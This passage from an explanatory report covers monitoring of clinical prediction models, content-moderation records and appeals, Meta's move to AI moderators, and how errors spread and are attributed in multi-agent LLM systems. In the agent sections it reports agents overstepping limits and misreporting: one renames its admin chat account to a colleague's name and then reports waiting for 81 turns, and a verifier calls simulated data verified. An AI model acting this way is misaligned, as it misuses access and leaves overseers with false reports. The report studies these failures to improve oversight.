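**Conditional exchangeability** means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The method also works if this holds only after adjusting for other recorded facts, such as age. It fails if doctors act on something unrecorded that affects the outcome, such as how ill a patient looks.

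**Time-constant selection bias** allows doctors to have unrecorded reasons for their treatment choices, as long as these distort the results by the same amount throughout. For patients with a given predicted risk, let R be the average risk without treatment and U the risk among those whom doctors leave untreated. If R − U stays the same, U changes by the same amount as R. In the example above, R is 30% and U is 15%. If R falls to 20%, U falls to 5%. U is 15 percentage points below the average risk both times, but it correctly shows the drop of 10 points.

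To detect such a change, the team used a version of a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. In a simplified version, the chart adds 0.3 when a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has no complication and subtracts 0.7 when the patient has one. If the prediction is right, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If the true risk has fallen to 15%, the total rises by an average of 0.15 per patient, or 30 after 200 patients. The full method checks every possible starting date for the change, looks for changes in either direction, and sets its alarm threshold by simulating what would happen if nothing had changed.

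In simulations, doctors' trust in the model sometimes delayed the alarm. Detection took much longer when the model became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, because few of the patients for whom the model was failing remained in the untreated group. Trust made little difference when the model became inaccurate for low-risk and high-risk patients alike. An overseer therefore needs some idea of which patients a model is likely to fail for before relying on this method.

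The team also tested what happens when the selection bias changes. In the worst case, doctors began to rely more on their own unrecorded judgement just as the model decayed, and the method's chance of detecting the decay fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But doctors may well start to trust their own judgement more somewhat later, after seeing a few bad predictions. A good intermediary should do this, and it would protect patients, but it would also make the decay harder to detect.

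The same paper tested the method on hospital records of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The researchers trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019, then ran the monitor on later records as if the model were in use. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May of that year. The alarm was plausible because the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were. But doctors never saw the model's predictions, so the test shows that the method can detect a change in real data, not how well it works when doctors respond to the AI.

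### Six ways to monitor one model

In a 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compared several ways to check a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment within five days. The overseer can check the model's average accuracy, its accuracy within particular groups of patients, or whether its predictions are overconfident in any group. The data for each check can come from ordinary care or from an experiment that assigns follow-up at random.

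| What the overseer checks | Assumptions with data from ordinary care | Assumptions with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of positive and negative predictions | Conditional exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| The same accuracy within chosen groups | Conditional exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| Overconfident risk estimates in any chosen group | Conditional exchangeability | None |

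Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting either option. The accuracy checks need it because they give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If only one in ten patients of a certain kind goes without follow-up, that patient counts ten times, to represent the other nine as well. If only one in 1,000 does, that patient counts 1,000 times and can distort the result. Accurate models make this problem worse because doctors follow them more consistently. When the checks use data from ordinary care, they also need an initial period in which the hospital learns how doctors respond to the predictions.

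The researchers simulated 12 scenarios in which the model suddenly became less accurate. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored the effects of follow-up. It was the fastest to detect the drop in accuracy when the model failed for all patients, but among the slowest in other scenarios. It was fast partly because follow-up had already prevented some of the predicted readmissions, which made the model look worse. For the same reason, it could raise a false alarm about a model that was working well.

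The check for overconfidence was consistently the best at detecting a problem among the methods that accounted for follow-up. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean that the model was never well calibrated for some group rather than that it has become worse.

Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who had follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because ordinary care already provided more data on patients without follow-up. For this model, Feng and colleagues conclude that checking ordinary records for overconfidence is a reasonable choice. That helps hospitals that can't randomise care, but the method relies on conditional exchangeability, the assumption that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices, and no amount of outcome data can confirm it.

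Better records of the doctor's decision would make the assumption easier to believe. If the doctor noted a brief reason for each choice, such as "lives alone" or "looks frail", and the hospital saved it with the choice and the prediction, the overseer could compare patients who were alike in those respects too.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Treatment usually makes a correct warning look wrong, because it prevents the predicted harm. Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it appear to come true. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that is more likely to readmit emergency patients because a model rated them as likely to return. The danger is greater when doctors withhold care because they expect it to fail.

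Suppose 200 patients are in intensive care, each with a 50% chance of survival if treatment continues. A model picks 100 of them at random and predicts that they will die. Doctors believe the predictions and stop treating those patients, and all 100 die. Of the other 100, who stay on treatment, 50 survive. The model's precision is 100%, and its recall is 67% because it predicted 100 of the 150 deaths. If the doctors had ignored it, both figures would have been 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and about 50 more patients would have lived.

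The deaths are unlikely to prompt a safety report because everyone expected them. Monitoring outcomes won't help either if doctors stop treatment for every patient the model predicts will die, because no one sees how those patients would have done with treatment. This is an extreme case of selective labels. If some doctors continue treatment, perhaps because a family insists, their patients' outcomes provide some evidence, though those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

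A hospital could instead run the model silently for a time, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. In the example, about half of the 100 patients would survive, which would show that the model is worthless. But a silent trial removes only the model's influence. If doctors already stop treating a certain kind of patient early, those patients will die during the trial too. A model trained on the hospital's past records will have learned to predict those deaths, so its predictions will appear correct.

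## What do content moderation records show, and what do they leave out?

Social media platforms keep much fuller records of AI decisions than hospitals do. Software makes most moderation decisions and can log each one. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires large platforms to publish data about the posts and accounts they restrict. These records can prove that a platform removed posts wrongly. They are much weaker evidence about harmful posts that stayed up, and they often don't show whether a person took part in a decision.

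### One post's route through moderation

Suppose a user posts a photo that shows the symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to detect nudity gives the photo a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform has set its software to remove anything that scores 0.95 or more, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest up. The moderator is the intermediary, but this photo scores 0.97, so the software removes it before any moderator sees it.

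The platform notifies the user, who can appeal and get a second review. If the photo had stayed up, another user could have reported it, which might also have led to a second review.

| Step | What the platform can record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The score | The platform |
| Threshold | Removal, referral to a moderator or no action | The platform |
| Human queue | The moderator's decision | The platform |
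| Notice | The rule, the penalty and any use of automation | The user; in the EU, the public sees similar data without the post |
| Appeal or report | Who objected, and to what | The person who objected; the platform; in the EU, the public sees totals |
| Second review | Whether the platform changed its decision | The same people as for the appeal or report |

If a post scores 0.3 and nobody reports it, the public sees no record of the decision at all.

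The thresholds are invented, but the photo is based on a real case. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how Meta's software removed a breast cancer awareness post from Instagram, even though the image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta set up the Board as an independent body to review its moderation decisions. After the Board took up the case, Meta improved the software's ability to read text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change helped send to human review another 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

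### Counting the harmful posts that stay up

When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author usually finds out and has a reason to complain, but when it wrongly leaves a harmful post up, the author is content and the people it harms may never see it. The Oversight Board reviews few posts, but it has overturned some of Meta's decisions to leave harmful ones up. One was a Facebook post in Polish that used coded language to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's automated systems had missed the code. More recently, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ruled against Meta for leaving up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

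A platform has to review a random sample to estimate how many harmful posts nobody has reported. Meta uses such samples to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025.

Measuring such small shares takes a lot of work. If the true figure is 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 15 violations on average, but could easily contain 8 or 23 by chance. To get within 0.005 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 2.3 million views. A platform can label fewer views by sampling risky content more heavily, but getting a reliable figure for a small language or a rare kind of harm still takes a lot of labeling.

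Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. An outsider who saw only the two figures would probably conclude that nudity on Instagram had increased.

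Even an accurate prevalence figure doesn't measure what share of harmful posts the platform caught. Suppose users upload 10,000 harmful posts in one month and the platform removes 9,000. The next month they upload 5,000 and it removes 4,000. In both months 1,000 harmful posts remain, but the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) distinguish samples of what users upload from samples of what is left after moderation, and argue that both are useful for audits. Outside researchers can usually sample only what is left, because they can't collect posts the platform has already removed.

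Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. This is a share of all content, most of which was never in danger of removal, so it does not show what share of removals were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts total removals for breaking its rules at less than 1% of content. If the true figures were 0.1% and 1%, one removal in ten would have been wrong. Both figures are upper limits, so the real share could be higher or lower.

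### Appeals as a test of a platform's target

Successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In their November 2026 paper, Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show how to use this minimum to test whether a platform has met its own target. The paper is theoretical and reports no moderation data.

Let D be the number of removals, R the number that the platform reverses on appeal, and b its error budget, the share of removals it allows itself to get wrong. If every reversal corrects a real error, the platform has missed its target whenever

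R / D > b.

The paper's example has one million removals, 47,000 reversals and a budget of 3%. The platform has admitted to errors in 4.7% of its removals, so it has missed the target. Some of those reversals may have been mistakes or goodwill gestures. If ε is the share that didn't correct a real error, the test becomes

(1 − ε) × R / D > b.

The budget allows 30,000 errors, so the finding fails only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals (about 36.2%) were not genuine.

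The minimum holds no matter how few people appeal, so the platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal. In the example, it would reach its limit of 30,000 after about 64% of the eventual reversals. A platform that would eventually make 150,000 reversals would reach the same limit after 20% of them.

The test does depend on some assumptions about the records:

- Every reversal concerns one of the removals in D, and the platform counts it only once. A reversal in March of a removal from February doesn't belong in March's total.
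- The second reviewer applies the same rules and the same standard to the same evidence.
- Each reversal corrects a real error under the platform's own policy, apart from the share ε. The policy itself may be a bad one.
- The platform set its target in advance, and the target applies to this particular group of removals.

The second assumption excludes many useful appeals. The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain, for example, that a post was satire. If a reviewer restores the post because of that explanation, the reversal doesn't count, since the first decision was made without it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that when a platform fails the test, the most likely explanation in practice is that its records of removals and appeals cover different cases, so an investigator should check this before blaming the moderation.

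Passing the test doesn't prove that a platform makes few wrongful removals. Few users may have appealed, or reviewers may have rejected appeals they should have granted. A platform could even pass by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. In some cases a platform can't fail, such as when users can appeal only 2% of removals and the budget for reversals is 3%. The paper recommends calling such a result uninformative.

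User reports provide a similar minimum for the number of harmful posts that the platform missed. Suppose a platform correctly removes one million posts, then removes another 140,000 that it had left up until somebody reported them. It found at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 harmful posts by itself, so its recall was at most 87.7%. Any unreported harmful posts would only lower that figure, so the platform can't have met a 95% target. But the million must include every removal of this kind of content. If a separate team removed another two million such posts, leaving them out would make recall look far too low.

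Agarwal and colleagues prove that an alarm which compares appeals with an audit is useless for detecting bad moderation. For example, experts might re-examine a random sample of removals and conclude that no more than 6% of removals were wrong. The alarm would then sound whenever reversals exceeded 6%. Genuine reversals are only some of the wrongful removals, so they can't exceed the audit's limit if it is correct. If moderation gets worse and the audit tracks the change, the limit rises too, and the alarm still doesn't sound. When it does sound, either the limit was too low or the two sets of records don't match.

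The simpler test needs an accuracy target. The DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their automated systems were, but not to set a target in advance. It also lets them calculate accuracy from complaints. A platform that defined accuracy as the share of decisions it hadn't reversed could raise its score by rejecting more complaints, so complaints couldn't be used as an independent check on the score.

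There are enough appeals to make the test useful. The European Commission reported that over two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to contest bad decisions, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong. The total also covers many platforms, so it can't be used to test any one of them.

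Some users take their complaints to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who go this far probably have stronger complaints than most, but the figure suggests that platforms reject some valid appeals.

### Contradictions in EU disclosures

Under the DSA, platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict a post or account, and must also publish regular reports with totals. Each statement gives the grounds for the decision and indicates whether software detected the post or made the decision. It doesn't include the post, so a reader can't judge whether the decision was right.

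Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common format for the reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The two sources should broadly agree. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, some did and others differed enormously:

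| Platform | Actions in the public database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X submits statements to the database only about illegal content, so the database omits X's enforcement of its own rules. X marked almost all of its statements as not automated, even though it reported acting on practically every post the day it appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) also found no delay between posting and action in any of the 628,000 statements that X filed between March and October 2024.

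X filed about 220,000 statements in the second half of 2025, or roughly 1,200 a day, which a team of people could handle. But it is hard to believe that users reported almost every post on the day it appeared and that a moderator always dealt with it that same day. X may have used automation without declaring it or entered the wrong dates. At least one of the two fields is almost certainly wrong, but an outsider can't tell which without X's internal records.

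Facebook and Instagram contradict themselves in a different way. Their reports describe extensive use of automated moderation, but they marked no statements as fully automated. The statements and the reports may define automation differently. For example, Meta might call a decision partly automated if a person was involved at any stage, while its reports use a narrower test. Trujillo and colleagues can't determine the cause from the published data, and they recommend that the Commission define the terms more precisely. Until it does, a reader of these statements can't tell whether anybody looked at a particular post before Meta removed it.

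The accuracy figures are also easy to misread. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation, but only 96% precision and 52% recall. All three can be true. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 520 of those and 22 harmless ones. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, but it is right about 99.95% of the million posts because nearly all of them are harmless and left up. Recall is low because the software missed 480 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts, which barely affect its accuracy.

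YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so wide that YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently.

Platforms must also report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could reveal whether moderation is worse in those with fewer speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

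Outsiders can learn more from moderation records when platforms label their decisions specifically. Shahi and colleagues examined sudden changes in moderation around the 2024 European elections. They couldn't tell why TikTok had suspended many accounts on one day in May, because the statements gave only generic reasons. But they could link a group of comments that LinkedIn removed in September to the elections with some confidence. LinkedIn had labelled the comments as harmful to elections or civic debate, and they dated from about mid-July, between the vote for the European Parliament and Parliament's vote for the Commission's president. In an extended version of the study, *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the database's early problems with consistency and completeness persisted a year after its launch.

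### Meta replaces human reviewers with AI

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. It planned to rely less on outside contractors, who had employed many of its moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The 90% in that title applies only to certain formats, for which Meta plans to have AI take over more than 90% of the review work by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

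Meta says the new systems are more accurate than people. In early tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In November, Meta claimed smaller improvements, saying that on average the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

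Some of Meta's employees are much less positive. In interviews with the Guardian, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), they said that the AI handles nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, that it wrongly removes posts, and that users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff.

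Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers made 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in a smaller one, and the AI made 670 and 200 on the same posts. The total would fall by 13%, but mistakes in the smaller language would double. Meta's average could hide such an increase, and there are too few employees' accounts to show how common the problem is. Testing human reviewers and the AI on the same posts, and reporting error rates for each language, would help settle the question.

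The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed the change. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues said the possible benefits included fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less disturbing material for human reviewers. They were concerned that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that it may be biased or invent things. They called for regular audits, independent oversight and published test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

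The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that the Board has also warned about systematic errors, which could affect millions of decisions. Among a thousand moderators, some may know a new slang word, and those who misread it will probably not all misread it in the same way. But a single model that misreads the word may repeat the mistake on every post that contains it.

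In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board asks the public for advice on when to send a post to a human reviewer, how appeals should work and how to audit moderation systems that use LLMs. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system for research it announced in October, so it may see records that the public can't.

### Which records change without the human step

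When moderators reviewed the posts that a classifier referred to them, each decision to leave a post up overrode the classifier. If the classifier referred 100,000 posts and moderators cleared 40,000, Meta had 40,000 examples of posts its software had wrongly suspected, less any that moderators cleared by mistake. A language model in the moderators' place still produces a decision for every post, but if it and the classifier learned from similar data, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

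Appeals also change if AI decides them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has deleted accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only to more AI. Meta has said people will still oversee the most complex decisions, including appeals from users who have lost their accounts. Both statements could be true if people supervise the appeals system without reading each appeal.

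An AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the original software will reject valid appeals. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, if the reviewer grants only half of the appeals that a person would have granted, reversals drop from 47,000 to 23,500, or 2.35% of removals. The platform then passes the test with its 3% budget, even though it made just as many wrongful removals and corrected fewer of them.

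Prevalence figures may also become harder to interpret. Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence and says its next reports will reflect this. A model that misses a coded insult may leave the post up and then label it harmless when it appears in the sample. The new figures may also not be comparable with the old ones, since retraining human reviewers was enough to change Instagram's figure for nudity by half. Meta could check for both problems by having people and AI label the same random sample for a while and publishing both sets of results.

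An AI reviewer can also improve the evidence. Meta could run the same model on thousands of old posts, or on one post translated into 24 languages, and compare the decisions. This would be much harder with human moderators, who get tired, remember earlier cases and leave the company. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still write the policies and will design, train and evaluate the AI systems. If they label random samples of posts without seeing the AI's decisions, Meta can directly measure the AI's mistakes, including those that nobody appeals or reports.

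The public may not be able to tell when Meta stops using a human reviewer for a particular kind of post. Meta already relied heavily on automation in the second half of 2025, but Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements in the EU's database from that period as fully automated. If they keep labelling them this way, their statements could look the same before and after Meta removes the reviewer.

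## What happens to an error when the next step is software or another AI agent?

A moderator can look at a flagged photo and recognise that it shows a medical symptom, but a payment program that receives a wrong amount in the right format will usually pay it.

### One wrong number, step by step

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to order laptops for its Leeds office. The office has 40 employees and 31 working laptops, so it needs 9 more, but an outdated inventory record lists only 13 laptops.

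| Step | What happens | What becomes of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent decides to look up the stock, work out the shortage and pass the order to a purchasing agent | No error yet |
| Call | The agent sends a request to the inventory program | No error yet |
| Result | The program returns "13" | The error enters, in the correct format |
| Updated notes | The agent writes "Leeds needs 27 laptops" | The 13 and its source have disappeared |
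| Handover | The agent tells the purchasing agent to order 27 laptops | An outdated record has become an instruction |
| Final answer | The purchasing agent reports an order for 27 laptops | The report is true, but 18 of the laptops are unnecessary |

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop more formally in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. An agent retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about it, plans, acts through a tool, and adds the result to its memory for the next round. The wrong number becomes a trusted input when it enters that memory. Until then, "13" is one program's answer, which the agent could compare with other records. Afterwards, the agent retrieves "Leeds needs 27 laptops" along with its other conclusions, and the purchasing agent receives only an instruction.

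Ordinary software can stop an error like this, for example with a limit of 20 laptops per order. But a check that relies on the same record as the agent repeats the agent's mistake. A rule that compared each order with the inventory record would let this one through, because the 13 laptops on record plus the 27 ordered make exactly 40.

### Errors with and without a warning

Agents are much better at noticing a fault when a tool reports it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes 1,920 trials in which six models worked through tasks such as trading and travel booking. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value.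 They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models. Models that reason at length before answering scored 9.3 points lower at detecting faults than similar models that don't. All six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may detect more. Kraishan measured detection from what the agents wrote, so a fault that an agent detected but didn't mention counted as missed.

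The wrong values mostly changed what the agents told the user and had little effect on the files and accounts the agents left behind. An overseer who checked only the final state of the system would therefore miss many of these errors. As in the Meta incident, the harm would come from a person who believed the answer.

One remedy is to turn wrong values into explicit errors, which the agent usually notices. For example, a few lines of code can reject a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity. This works only for values that a rule can exclude, so an incorrect count of thirteen laptops would still get through because thirteen is a plausible number.

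Messages between agents can go wrong in similar ways. For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times, in most cases delaying, deleting or altering a message. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, since an incomplete message looks like any other. It was zero when the message handing over the evidence never arrived, since the work then stopped.

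In one run, a verifier agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was still correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the evidence was incomplete. Some of the silent failures would therefore not have harmed the user.

Teams of agents that passed evidence along a single route completed about 3% of tasks when a message went wrong. Teams that also sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision completed 53%. The direct copy bypassed the point where the researchers had inserted the fault. A second route protects against damage in transit, but if the worker had found the wrong evidence, both copies would be wrong.

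### The renamed account

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name.

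Any one of those 81 reports looks like an ordinary delay. An overseer would have to go back to the renaming to see why no reply could come. Restarting the agent from an earlier point wouldn't fix everything, because the chat system would keep the new name.

Repeating a step can also do damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models duplicated such actions in 56% to 74% of episodes. In one comparison, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every action carried an identifier that let the receiving program recognise a repeat. The receiving program was a good check in this case because its designers had anticipated the error.

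### Ninety-five failed runs

The main part of the same November 2026 study covers 95 other failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions using web searches and code. For each run, the study identifies the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run with these values, the error would occur at step 18 and become visible at step 85.

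The gap is long partly because the study places the symptom where the agents give their wrong final output or the run ends, so the early start of the errors is more informative. About 42% of the errors were bad decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications. In some of the fabrications, an agent passed placeholder text to a tool instead of a real access key or file location, and the tool reported success.

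In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached an agent that did nothing about it. In 41 of those 60 runs, the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

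An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned. In the laptop example, an agent would try another supplier while still believing that Leeds needs 27 laptops.

These figures can't show how often agents correct their mistakes, because the study includes only runs that failed. Agents could have fixed 905 of 1,000 such errors and still left 95 failures like these. The figures do suggest that someone investigating a failure would often find the necessary evidence in the trace.

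Claude, Anthropic's AI model, annotated the traces by reading each one in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. It had to tie each step it named to a specific place in the trace so that readers could check it, and software tested whether the forms were complete and used the permitted terms. Wang and colleagues report no measure of how often a human annotator would agree with Claude.

The researchers also compared Claude's answers with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the decisive step in each run. Claude placed the start of the error at the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier answer can be consistent with the label, since an error in a plan can be harmless until an agent acts on it. The researchers checked the 11 later answers by hand and found that in most of them, the agents had repaired the labeled error and a different one had caused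 the failure. The comparison gives some support to the finding that errors start early, but it doesn't test the 72% and 88% figures, which rest on Claude's reading.

Other failures start later. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked together over several rounds. Most failures involved poor correction or poor group decisions rather than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. For example, a group may discuss a correct answer that only a minority supports and end up rejecting it. Both studies still suggest that weak correction is a large part of the problem.

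A simple model from Wang and colleagues shows how much correction can matter. Suppose an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run at each later step. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agents never correct errors, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step.

### Naming the agent and the step

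Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. If τ is the failed run, and τᵢ is what would have happened after correcting step i and letting the agents continue, the decisive step is

i* = the smallest i for which τᵢ succeeds.

Who&When is the standard test of methods for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. It has 184 failed runs with human labels, 58 from a hand-crafted team of agents and 126 from teams that software assembled automatically. The hand-crafted runs are longer, with a median of about 32 steps compared with 10. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based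 Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the easier standard, because one agent may act many times and a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

**Replay with corrected steps.** The most direct way to find the decisive error is to correct a step, run the rest again and see whether the task now succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce training data. A model given the right answer proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the team labelled the first step whose correction made the run succeed as the decisive error. They also inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples, and it then diagnosed new failures from their logs, without replaying them.

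In one case, agents gave the wrong region as the one with the highest sales of infant formula. Another model attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. AgenTracer's model traced it to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. That mistake became apparent only from evidence at step 11.

Replay can mislead because agents don't always behave the same way twice. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A rerun may therefore succeed by luck. If an uncorrected rerun had a 20% chance of success, a search that tried each step once would have a 67% chance of stopping within the first five steps, even if none of them mattered. Several reruns per step would reduce this problem but require more computation.

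*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces a wrong final output back through the steps that supplied its information. EMFA then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error appeared, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful work. A language model then receives up to four suspected causes and judges which repair would have prevented the failure. This judgment is an informed guess, because EMFA doesn't rerun the task. When the researchers removed the part that traces how errors spread, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on the hand-crafted runs.

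**Filters for suspicious steps.** Language models get worse at finding the step that caused a failure as logs get longer. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AgenTracer's) introduces DuoTrace, a filter that shortens the logs. It learns what steps in successful runs look like, then keeps the 20% of steps in a failed run that differ most from them, along with any steps directly connected to that 20%. Another model then looks for the cause among the remaining steps. The filter raised GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the correct step from 16.3% to 29.9%. But an unusual step isn't always the cause, and the filter may remove a mistake that looks ordinary.

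| Method | Agent accuracy, hand-crafted runs | Step accuracy, hand-crafted runs | Agent accuracy, automatic runs | Step accuracy, automatic runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT, an existing judging method | 72.4% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 58.7% |

None of these methods had access to the correct answer to the task. FAMAS needs that answer and compares many reruns. It reached a higher step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs (41.4%) but only 23.8% on the others. The methods also use different underlying models, so small differences in the table mean little. There were only 58 hand-crafted runs, so EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method in its own comparison is a difference of two runs.

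Even DuoTrace with CORRECT identifies the wrong step in half of the 184 runs. At this level of accuracy, the methods can help an investigator decide where to look first, but they can't establish who was responsible.

The scores may also overstate what the methods can do. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) proposes giving a predictor only part of the evidence, such as the agents' names or the positions of the steps. If the predictor can still guess the labels, a high score doesn't show that a method compared one step with another. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, has better-founded labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created its 12,326 failures by taking successful runs and inserting into each one an error that changed the result. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable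 answer.

### An answer no agent wrote

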